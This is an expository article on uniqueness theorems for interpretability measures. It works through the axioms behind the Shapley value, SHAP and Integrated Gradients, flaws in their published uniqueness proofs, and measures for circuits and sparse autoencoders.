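# Uniqueness theorems as a test of interpretability metrics

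## What a uniqueness theorem says and which measures it is applied to

Interpretability research is the study of how a trained machine-learning model, usually a neural network, turns its inputs into its outputs. Much of the work involves measuring things such as how much each input contributed to a prediction, how well a proposed mechanism accounts for a behaviour, or how meaningful a pattern of internal activity is. Researchers have proposed many measures for each of these, and they often disagree. A uniqueness theorem states that only one measure meets a given list of requirements. Some researchers treat such a theorem as a sign that the measure is principled, while others think it settles much less than it appears to.

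A model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, F(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂), returns 1 for the input (1, 3). An attribution assigns each input, or each internal component, a number for how much it contributed to an output. Most attribution methods measure these contributions against a reference input, called a baseline. The model outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so there is one unit of output to divide between x₁ and x₂.

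Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compared two ways of dividing the credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the model's gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input) along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Every point on that line has the form (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller number and only x₁ affects the output. The attribution is therefore (1, 0). The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The first feature to switch changes nothing, because the other is still at 0, and the second raises the output to 1. Each feature switches second in half of the orders, so the attribution is (1/2, 1/2).

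Both calculations are correct. Integrated Gradients credits the input that limits the output, and the Shapley value credits both inputs because the result needs both. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer, even though they were promoting a method of their own. The two methods also disagree on smooth models, which lack the minimum function's sharp corner. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that for (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Disagreement is worse on realistic models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means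 the same order of importance and 0 means no relation.

It is hard to show by experiment which attribution is right. One can alter the pixels to which a method gives most credit and measure how far the model's score falls, but the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from artefacts of the altered data. Later researchers built many more tests, but *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) reports that those tests disagree about which method is best.

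### Axioms and what one can prove from them

An axiom is a requirement that a measure must meet, stated exactly enough to prove things from it. "Attributions should be fair" is too vague to qualify. Four axioms recur in work on attribution:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
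- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal attributions.

Each has one formula for a model and another for a game. In the table, Aᵢ(F) is the attribution to feature i when model F receives input x with baseline x′, as defined in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). A game is a value function v that assigns an output v(S) to every subset S of the full feature set N, with v(∅) = 0. The value function therefore determines what it means for a feature to be absent. Feature i's share in the game is φᵢ(v).

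| Axiom | For a model F | For a game v |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′) | Σᵢ φᵢ(v) = v(N) |
| Linearity | Aᵢ(aF + bG) = a·Aᵢ(F) + b·Aᵢ(G) | φᵢ(av + bw) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w) |
| Dummy | If F does not vary with xᵢ, then Aᵢ(F) = 0 | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Symmetry | If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F) | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |

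Game theorists call completeness "efficiency", and users of SHAP, a family of attribution methods based on the Shapley value, call it "local accuracy".

The axioms are easiest to apply to a model that adds up separate effects, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). For f₁ alone, the dummy axiom gives x₂ no credit, so completeness gives x₁ the whole change, f₁(x₁) − f₁(x′₁). The same argument gives x₂ the whole change in f₂, and linearity lets us add the two results. Any method that satisfies these three axioms must give this answer, so the argument is a simple uniqueness theorem. Methods begin to disagree when inputs interact, but they can agree when inputs don't. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) proves that Integrated Gradients and three other common methods all produce exact Shapley values on a linear model with a zero baseline.

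The axioms still determine the attributions for some functions with interactions. For F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), completeness makes the attributions add up to 1 and symmetry makes them equal, so each is 1/2. The axioms do not determine the attributions for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), because symmetry does not apply when the two inputs have unequal values, and completeness fixes only the total. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all four axioms, and so does any fixed weighted average of the two. Sundararajan and Najmi point out more generally that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms once features can take continuous values.

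Choosing among them takes a further axiom. One option is proportionality, which says that if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, credit should be proportional to the inputs. In the cubic example, the inputs are in the ratio 5 to 1. The attributions 180 and 36 are in the same ratio, but the Shapley value's 170 and 46 are not, so proportionality rules it out. Someone who prefers the Shapley value can instead require demand monotonicity, which says that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi derive one method or the other depending on which of these axioms they add. People who disagree about the numbers can then debate the axioms, which they can at least do in general terms.

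### Unique among what?

A uniqueness theorem, also called a characterization, proves that exactly one measure in a stated class satisfies a given list of axioms. Uniqueness depends on the class as well as the axioms. For example, the four axioms single out the Shapley value when each feature is either present or absent, but they don't determine a unique measure when features vary continuously.

The axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn need to single out Integrated Gradients depend on which class of methods they consider. Two axioms are enough among monotone path methods, which integrate the gradient along a path where no feature reverses direction: symmetry, and an axiom that a feature's units of measurement should not matter. To single it out among all attribution methods that use a baseline, they need a longer list, for instance linearity, completeness, dummy and a stronger condition that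 combines symmetry with monotonicity. A narrower class requires fewer axioms, but someone then has to justify excluding the methods outside it.

A uniqueness theorem proved for one class of functions can also fail when applied to another. Several early claims about Integrated Gradients relied on proofs from the economics of cost-sharing, which studies how to split the bill for a joint project. In that setting the cost never falls as demand rises, but a neural network's output can fall when an input increases. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives counterexamples to these claims.

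Uniqueness also depends on the whole list of axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that if we drop any one of three axioms behind the Shapley value, some other attribution satisfies the remaining two. For the model x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline (0, 0, 0), for example, the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. Without symmetry, we may add the features in one fixed order and credit each with the change it makes, which gives (0, 0, 1). Without completeness, we may use the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the others with equal weight. Each feature then gets 1/4, and a quarter of the output is left unattributed. Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications* (2001), a standard guide for economists, treats this independence of the axioms as part of any sound characterization.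 A reader can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting a single axiom.

An impossibility theorem proves that no measure satisfies a given list of axioms. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a four-line proof of one in *The Attribution Impossibility*, which they also checked by computer. Suppose two features of a credit model carry much the same information, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. If the model is trained twice from different random seeds, one version may rely on income and the other on the ratio. In that case, no ranking of the features can be faithful (it follows the attributions of the model in question), stable (it is the same for both versions) and complete (it puts every pair in order, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom). A complete ranking must put one feature first, say income. Stability then requires income to come first for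 the version that relies on the ratio too, which makes the ranking unfaithful to that version. Caraker and colleagues give up the demand for a complete ranking. They average attributions over many trained models and report a tie between the two features.

### Attributions, faithfulness scores and feature scores

Uniqueness theorems apply most naturally to attributions. Attributions are always relative to a baseline, and no baseline is neutral. Sarpong and Commey return to x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0). For the same model and prediction, it gives (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), because only x₂ differs between that baseline and the input.

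Faithfulness scores apply to explanations of a model's internal workings. Researchers often describe a language model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose connections carry one component's output to another, although how finely to divide it is, as *MechRL* (2026) puts it, a modelling choice. A circuit is a subset of those components and connections that someone proposes as the part that produces a behaviour. To test the proposal, researchers use ablation: they replace a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with a value taken from another input. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, as scored by some stated test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this one:

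Faithfulness(C) = E[m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] / E[m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

Here m is a measure of performance, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and E is the average over a set of inputs. If the full model scores 10 on average, the circuit alone 8 and the fully ablated model 2, faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for a different quantity, the divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, where a perfect score is 0. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), even a high score shows only how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on that circuit.

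The remaining measures score learned features. A sparse autoencoder turns a network's activation vector x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from z as a sum of a few learned features. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes too many nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one thing a person could name. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines quality as how closely the learned features match meaningful ones. Nobody has a list of a real network's meaningful features, so researchers use proxies, and the choice of proxy changes how autoencoders rank. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of such tests, found that one hierarchical design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, was far better than its rivals at keeping concepts apart but slightly worse at rebuilding activations.

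### Four grades of support

These measures have four grades of mathematical support. Measures in the highest grade are fully determined by a theorem. The Shapley value of a game is one example, provided that v is already given, because it is the only value that satisfies the Shapley axioms.

The next group of measures is fixed once the user supplies some inputs. To explain a model with the Shapley value, for example, someone has to supply the value function v. Gevaert and Saeys break down every attribution method that works by removing features into three choices: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove a feature, and how to combine the results into a score. Shapley's axioms concern the third choice.

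Measures in the next tier meet stated requirements, but nobody has shown that they are the only ones that do. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) treat an interpretation as a human-readable program whose steps correspond to parts of the network. Their axioms require the steps, both individually and in sequence, to reproduce the network's intermediate results and to leave its output unchanged when substituted into it. Each requirement must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. They describe the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. An interpretation that satisfies the axioms has met a real standard, but rival interpretations may satisfy them too.

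The lowest grade is for measures that someone has simply stipulated. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) propose a score for whether a learned feature has a single meaning. Their case for it is experimental. The score agrees with established indicators and is less sensitive than a rival score to the geometry of the underlying network.

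A measure with a low grade can still be useful. Practitioners often judge a sparse autoencoder during training by a rough composite of its reconstruction error, its sparsity and its share of features that never activate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared that composite with a much more resource-intensive evaluation of whether each feature has a single meaning. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the features' strongest activations and only 0.36 across all activations. Someone who cares mainly about strong activations can therefore use the composite with some confidence, even without a uniqueness theorem to support it.

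People disagree about how much the higher grades are worth. Some think a uniqueness theorem is the best reason to trust a measure, because anyone who rejects the measure must then say which axiom they reject. Others reply that the theorem only moves the choice into the inputs the user supplies. Sundararajan and Najmi even called the Shapley uniqueness result "meaningless" because so many different methods invoke it. A third group would start from a task, such as finding a fault in a model or predicting how it will respond to a changed input, and keep whichever measure helps people do it.

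## The case for axioms: the Shapley value and SHAP

People who trust uniqueness theorems usually begin with the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a joint gain satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. They argue for using it on models because people can often agree on what any sensible attribution has to do, even though experiments can't easily show which attribution is right. Van Batenburg (2025) notes in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* that users can judge the formula by its axioms without understanding the formula itself.

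### Shapley's theorem and its proof

For example, a game could have two players, such as two features of a model. The output is 0 with both absent, 10 with only feature 1, 20 with only feature 2, and 50 with both. If feature 1 joins first, it adds 10 and feature 2 then adds 40. If feature 2 joins first, it adds 20 and feature 1 then adds 30. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so feature 1 gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and feature 2 gets (40 + 20)/2 = 30.

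For n players the formula is

φᵢ(v) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out player i. The fraction is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In Shapley (1967), a paper called *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, the value is a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

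Other averages seem just as natural. Gevaert and Saeys consider one that gives each player the average worth of all the coalitions the player belongs to. In their three-player example, players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone. The pairs are worth 3 (players 1 and 2), 5 (players 1 and 3) and 7 (players 2 and 3), and all three together are worth 8. The players would receive 4.25, 5 and 6, a total of 15.25, but there is only 8 to share. A player who never adds anything would also receive a share, since that player still belongs to coalitions with players who do. Shapley's theorem implies that every alternative to the Shapley value breaks at least one of the four axioms.

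The proof starts with the simplest possible games. For any nonempty group T, the unanimity game u_T pays 1 if every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Multiply it by a constant c, and three of the axioms leave no freedom at all:

1. Players outside T never change the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives them 0.
2. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares.
3. The shares must add up to c by completeness, so each member of T gets c/|T|.

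Next, we can write every game as a sum of unanimity games, v = Σ c_T u_T, in exactly one way. Start with the single players, where c_T is just the player's worth alone. For each larger group, c_T is whatever worth remains after subtracting the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it. Gevaert and Saeys give the general formula, which adds and subtracts the worths of the subsets of T in alternation:

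c_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(L), summed over every L ⊆ T.

There are 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games, and it takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to specify a game, so the unanimity games form a basis for the space of games.

Linearity then extends the answer from the unanimity games to every game. Player i's share of v has to be the sum of i's shares in the pieces:

φᵢ(v) = Σ c_T / |T|, summed over every T that contains i.

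In the two-player game, the coefficients are 10 for feature 1, 20 for feature 2, and 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 for the pair. Each feature gets its own coefficient plus half of the pair's, so the shares are again 20 and 30. In the three-player example, only players 2 and 3 create more together than their parts do, with a surplus of 1. Splitting that surplus equally gives shares of 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8.

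So at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders satisfies them. In any order, each player adds to the total reached by the players before them, so the contributions sum to v(N). A dummy adds nothing in any order. If two players are interchangeable, swapping them in every order swaps their contributions, so their averages are equal. A player's contribution to a sum of games is the sum of their contributions to each game.

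The second formula also shows what someone accepts by accepting the axioms. Whatever a group produces only by being together, its members split equally.

### Young's theorem

Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to connect with explanation. Someone who wants to understand one model has little reason to add it to another. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), a study of Shapley values for language models, sets linearity aside because it never combines games.

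H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that one can reach the Shapley value without it. His theorem keeps completeness and symmetry and replaces both linearity and dummy with monotonicity. Suppose a player's contribution to every group is at least as large in game v as in game w:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S without i.

Then monotonicity requires φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w). This is easier to defend to someone who has never seen the formula. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more in every context, the feature's score shouldn't go down.

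The axiom implies that a player's share can depend only on that player's own contributions. If a player makes identical contributions in two games, we can apply the axiom in both directions, so the player's shares must be equal. The dummy axiom follows. In a game where every group is worth 0, symmetry and completeness give everyone 0. A dummy in any other game also contributes 0 to every group, so it must get 0 too.

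The full proof uses the unanimity games again, removing them one at a time. Deleting a unanimity game that doesn't involve player i changes none of i's contributions, so i's share stays the same. We repeat this until every remaining group contains i. Any other players who belong to all of those groups are interchangeable with i. We can find the shares of players missing from at least one group by deleting further unanimity games. By completeness, the rest of the total belongs to i and the players interchangeable with i, and by symmetry they share it equally.

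To find feature 1's share in the two-player game, we can delete the term 20 u₂, which doesn't involve feature 1. The remaining game is 10 u₁ + 20 u₁₂, worth 30 in total. To find feature 2's share of that game, we can delete 10 u₁ as well. Only 20 u₁₂ is left, and symmetry gives each feature 10. Feature 2 therefore gets 10 of the 30, and feature 1 gets 20, as before. This argument doesn't assume that shares add up across games.

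Two different lists of axioms therefore lead to the same formula. A critic who rejects only linearity must still answer the argument from the other list, which does not include it. But both lists include completeness and symmetry, so a critic who rejects either of those axioms can reject both arguments.

### How Lundberg and Lee brought the theorem to models

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They began by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right:

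g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M.

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the output with every feature absent, and φᵢ is feature i's attribution. They called any method whose explanations take this form an additive feature attribution method, and showed that six existing methods qualify. One is LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input. Two others, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit backwards through a neural network from output to input. The other three already used formulas from game theory.

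Lundberg and Lee then asked for three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input gets zero, and all six methods already met it. Consistency is Young's monotonicity, restated for models. They concluded that the Shapley value is the only additive method with all three properties, and that any method in the class not based on it must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

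That is why Lundberg and Lee called the approach unified. Before their paper, a user had six methods and no obvious way to choose among them. If the theorem holds, the methods that disagree with the Shapley value are either approximations to it or mistakes. The theorem does not specify the value function, so Lundberg and Lee used the model's expected output given the features in S.

The theorem also gave them a way to repair LIME. LIME's designers had chosen by judgment how much weight each altered copy should get in the fit. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the fit return Shapley values. A copy that keeps s of the M features gets

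(M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of size s. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the fit to be exact for the empty and full inputs. In the two-feature game, this means φ₁ + φ₂ = 50. The two single-feature inputs each get weight 1/2, so the fit minimizes (10 − φ₁)²/2 + (20 − φ₂)²/2. The best compromise exceeds both targets by the same amount, which gives 20 and 30 once more. The resulting algorithm, Kernel SHAP, needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

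Consistency also exposed a fault in the Saabas method, which people were using to explain decision trees. The method follows the input down the branches and credits each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Suppose a tree predicts a risk score of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 for everyone else, and all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. If the tree splits on fever first, then for a patient with both symptoms the average goes from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so cough gets 40. Now suppose a second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. For the same patient, the average goes from 25 to 50 and then to 90, so cough gets only 25. Cough has a larger effect in the second model but receives less credit. With the Shapley value, its credit rises from 30 to 35. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for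 Tree Ensembles* (2018) calls SHAP a "strict theoretical improvement" over the Saabas method because it removes this kind of fault.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the axioms match people's intuitions. They told participants how a simple score worked and asked them to divide the credit. In one task, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone but 2 with both, and 30 people divided the score of 2 between the symptoms. In the other, three men answered five, four and zero questions correctly, and together earned $5 because the best score was five. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Across the two tasks, the most common answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with rival methods. This is some evidence that people find the axioms fair in puzzles small enough to understand completely, but it doesn't show that the axioms suit a model nobody understands.

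### The missing symmetry axiom

Young's theorem needs symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee left it off their list, arguing that consistency already implies it. Consistency does not imply symmetry, and van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam gives a counterexample.

Suppose a model outputs 0 when two features are both absent, 1 when only one is present, and 3 when both are present. One attribution method removes features from the full input one at a time, in an order that is the same for every model, and credits each feature with the resulting fall in output. If feature 1 is removed first, the output falls from 3 to 1, so feature 1 gets 2. Removing feature 2 then takes the output from 1 to 0, so feature 2 gets 1.

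This rule has all three properties on Lundberg and Lee's list, but it does not produce the Shapley value. The credits add up to 3, so it satisfies local accuracy. It gives absent features zero credit by definition. It is also consistent, because each feature's credit is one of its own marginal contributions, so a change to the model that lowers none of those contributions cannot lower the credit. Yet the rule gives the two features 2 and 1 even though they are interchangeable, while the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

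Van Batenburg traces the mistake to a step in the supplementary proof where Lundberg and Lee swap two features and expect the attributions to swap with them, which already assumes symmetry. Aaron Fisher found the same error, and discussed it with Lundberg, while writing *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, an undated online comment. He proves the more general result that any weighted average over the orders satisfies Lundberg and Lee's conditions. The Shapley value is the special case in which all orders have equal weight.

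Adding symmetry to the list doesn't quite repair the theorem. Lundberg and Lee's version of symmetry also covers features absent from the input, so no method can satisfy all the conditions at once. Suppose feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, and the two would contribute equally if both were available. Missingness gives feature 2 zero credit, so symmetry gives feature 1 zero credit too, even though feature 1 produced the output.

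Van Batenburg therefore restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. He proves that, with those two changes, the Shapley value is the only explanation that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. To do this, he turns the model into a game among the present features, shows that each property corresponds to one of Young's axioms, and applies Young's theorem. He also corrects the formula for the values, since the version printed in 2017 can fail local accuracy when some features are absent. Fisher calls the error a small typo, and Lundberg and Lee list it in their errata.

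The repair doesn't change the SHAP values, but it invalidates some arguments that relied on the original theorem. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that Saabas values must violate consistency because they differ from SHAP values. That doesn't follow, since the fixed-order rule also differs from SHAP and is consistent. The Saabas method does violate consistency, but it does so because its order changes with the tree, as in the fever and cough example. Sarpong and Commey (2026) and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still state the flawed theorem, without symmetry.

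Symmetry is also a stronger assumption than the word "redundant" suggests. Fisher imagines an analyst who starts with a 10% estimate that a health worker has COVID-19. Learning about a fever raises the estimate to 20%, but if the analyst has already seen a positive swab test, the fever only raises it from 96% to 99%. Averaged over all orders of the three facts in the example, fever gets about 7 percentage points. Clinics usually check for fever before they take a swab, and in the orders where the swab comes last, fever gets 10 points. Fisher argues that someone who knows how the evidence normally arrives could reasonably give those orders more weight. In a debugging session with no natural order, equal weights are a sensible default. The user has to choose the weights in both cases, though the original theorem made that choice look unnecessary.

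### What approximations lose

Someone who accepts every axiom may still be unable to compute the Shapley value exactly. The exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Most users therefore approximate the value, and an approximation isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axioms that justified the exact one.

A common shortcut is to sample some of the orders. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the contributions within each sampled order still add up correctly, so completeness still holds. Symmetry generally fails because a sample is one of Fisher's unequal weightings. Interchangeable features may get different scores until the sample is large. With a single order, the two-feature game at the start gives either 10 and 40 or 30 and 20.

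Language models add a further problem because they usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Naudot and colleagues studied four ways to attribute a language model's answer to parts of its prompt. The first calculates Shapley values and queries the model afresh whenever the formula calls for a subset of the parts. The second stores each answer and reuses it. The third slides a window along the prompt and calculates Shapley values only within the window, leaving the rest of the prompt in place. The fourth, leave-one-out, removes one part at a time and records the change.

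| Method | Approximate model calls for 10 features | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, stored answers | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window of 3 | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

Sampling a new answer for each query breaks completeness because the formula uses each intermediate subset more than once, with opposite signs, and relies on the terms cancelling. Suppose that in the two-feature game the model returns 10 for feature 1 alone on the first query and 14 on the second. Feature 1 still gets 20, but feature 2 gets (20 + 36)/2 = 28, so the scores sum to 2 less than the output. Averaging several answers per query reduces the error but may not eliminate it. The "yes" entries for symmetry and dummy in that row are also weaker than they look, because Naudot and colleagues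 count an axiom as satisfied if the rule obeys it whenever the sampled answers match. A sentence that has no real effect on the model can still get a nonzero score by chance.

Leave-one-out violates efficiency. In the two-feature game, removing feature 1 lowers the value by 30 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 40, so the scores add up to 70 when the total is only 50. The sliding window violates efficiency too, and it also violates symmetry because features near the ends of the prompt appear in fewer windows. Naudot and colleagues show this with a game of four features, a, b, c and d. The pairs ab and bc are worth 1, all four together are worth 2, and every other group is worth 0. Features a and c are interchangeable, but their algorithm gives a 1 and c 3/4, and the four scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2. Their written proof has different numbers because it leaves out the features outside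 the window, but both axioms fail either way.

Naudot and colleagues also ran the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, with prompts that listed a patient's symptoms and asked for a likely disease. Attributions from stored answers stayed close to the fresh-answer version most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out varied most, and a window of three fell in between. Oddly, the fresh-answer version, which they used as the gold standard, lacks completeness. Storing answers restores all three axioms and cuts the number of calls, but they warn that it can make the model look less random than it is in use. The axioms then hold for one set of recorded answers, which may not match what the model would do next time.

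*Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models that work in teams, has a similar gap between the definition and the calculation. To measure how much each model adds to its team, the paper treats the models as players and the team's performance as the value function. It lists Shapley's four axioms and, on the strength of his uniqueness theorem, adopts his value as "the definition of compositional strength rather than one heuristic among many".

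Running a whole team of models for every subset takes too much computation, however, so Feng and colleagues report leave-one-out scores. They checked these against exact Shapley values for one pool of four small models. The ordinary correlation was 0.66, but the rank correlation was only 0.42, and the leave-one-out scores were usually lower because the remaining models could make up for the missing one. Their main finding is that a model's score on its own poorly predicts what it adds to a team. In 12 of 15 settings, they found no significant rank correlation between the two. But they measured what a model adds by leave-one-out scores, which ranked the models quite differently from the Shapley value in the one pool they checked, so the finding may not hold for the quantity that the axioms define.

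## The case for axioms: Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value can take a lot of computation even if one only samples the orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that Integrated Gradients needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations for the whole image. They also argued that Integrated Gradients follows uniquely from axioms, but their proof was wrong, and later researchers had to add axioms to repair it.

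### Path methods and completeness

A path method changes the input gradually from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, and records how much of each small change in the output comes from each feature. If γ(t) is the position at time t, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, feature i's attribution is

Aᵢ(F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × (dγᵢ/dt) dt.

Here ∂F/∂xᵢ is the output's sensitivity to feature i at that point, and dγᵢ/dt is how fast feature i is moving. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′), on which feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The formula becomes

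IGᵢ(F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input model to explain why the gradient at the input isn't enough to assign credit. The model's output equals the input until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that uses only this gradient gives the input no credit, even though the input raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the input goes from 0 to 2, and gives the input a credit of 1.

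Every path method satisfies completeness if the model is smooth. By the chain rule, the features' contributions at time t add up to the rate at which the output is changing, so

Σᵢ Aᵢ(F) = ∫₀¹ (d/dt) F(γ(t)) dt = F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) = F(x) − F(x′).

This is the fundamental theorem of line integrals. The path affects only how the total is divided among the features. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the split for x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any rising curve between these points divides the unit square in two. The area below the curve is x₁'s attribution, and the area above it is x₂'s. The straight line gives each feature 1/2, and a curve that lies below it gives more to x₂.

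Neural networks aren't smooth everywhere, because common components such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with 0) have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that completeness holds as long as the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The output's rate of change must be limited, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the path itself. The model max(x₁, x₂) fails the second condition when we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole path lies on the kink, so Integrated Gradients is undefined there.

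### How the 2017 uniqueness claim failed

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry. They acknowledged that the Shapley value satisfies all these axioms too, because it averages over many paths, but they considered it too computationally demanding and preferred a single path.

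"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" bases its claim about path methods on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project. In Friedman's setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody's share is negative. He showed that under those conditions the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction along the path.

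*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the axioms then don't rule out non-monotone paths, which double back. The paper's counterexample is x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the way up because x₁ is still 0. Moving across raises the output from 0 to 1, which gives x₁ an attribution of 1, and moving down lowers it back to 0, which gives x₂ an attribution of −1. The result is (1, −1). A monotone path can only run along the bottom edge, where the output is always 0, so it gives (0, 0).

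The result can be arbitrarily extreme. For the same model at (1, 1), Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that circles the unit square n times before taking the straight line. This path gives 0.5 + n to x₁ and 0.5 − n to x₂, so a thousand circuits give 1,000.5 and −999.5. The method still satisfies all four axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues thought would exclude it.

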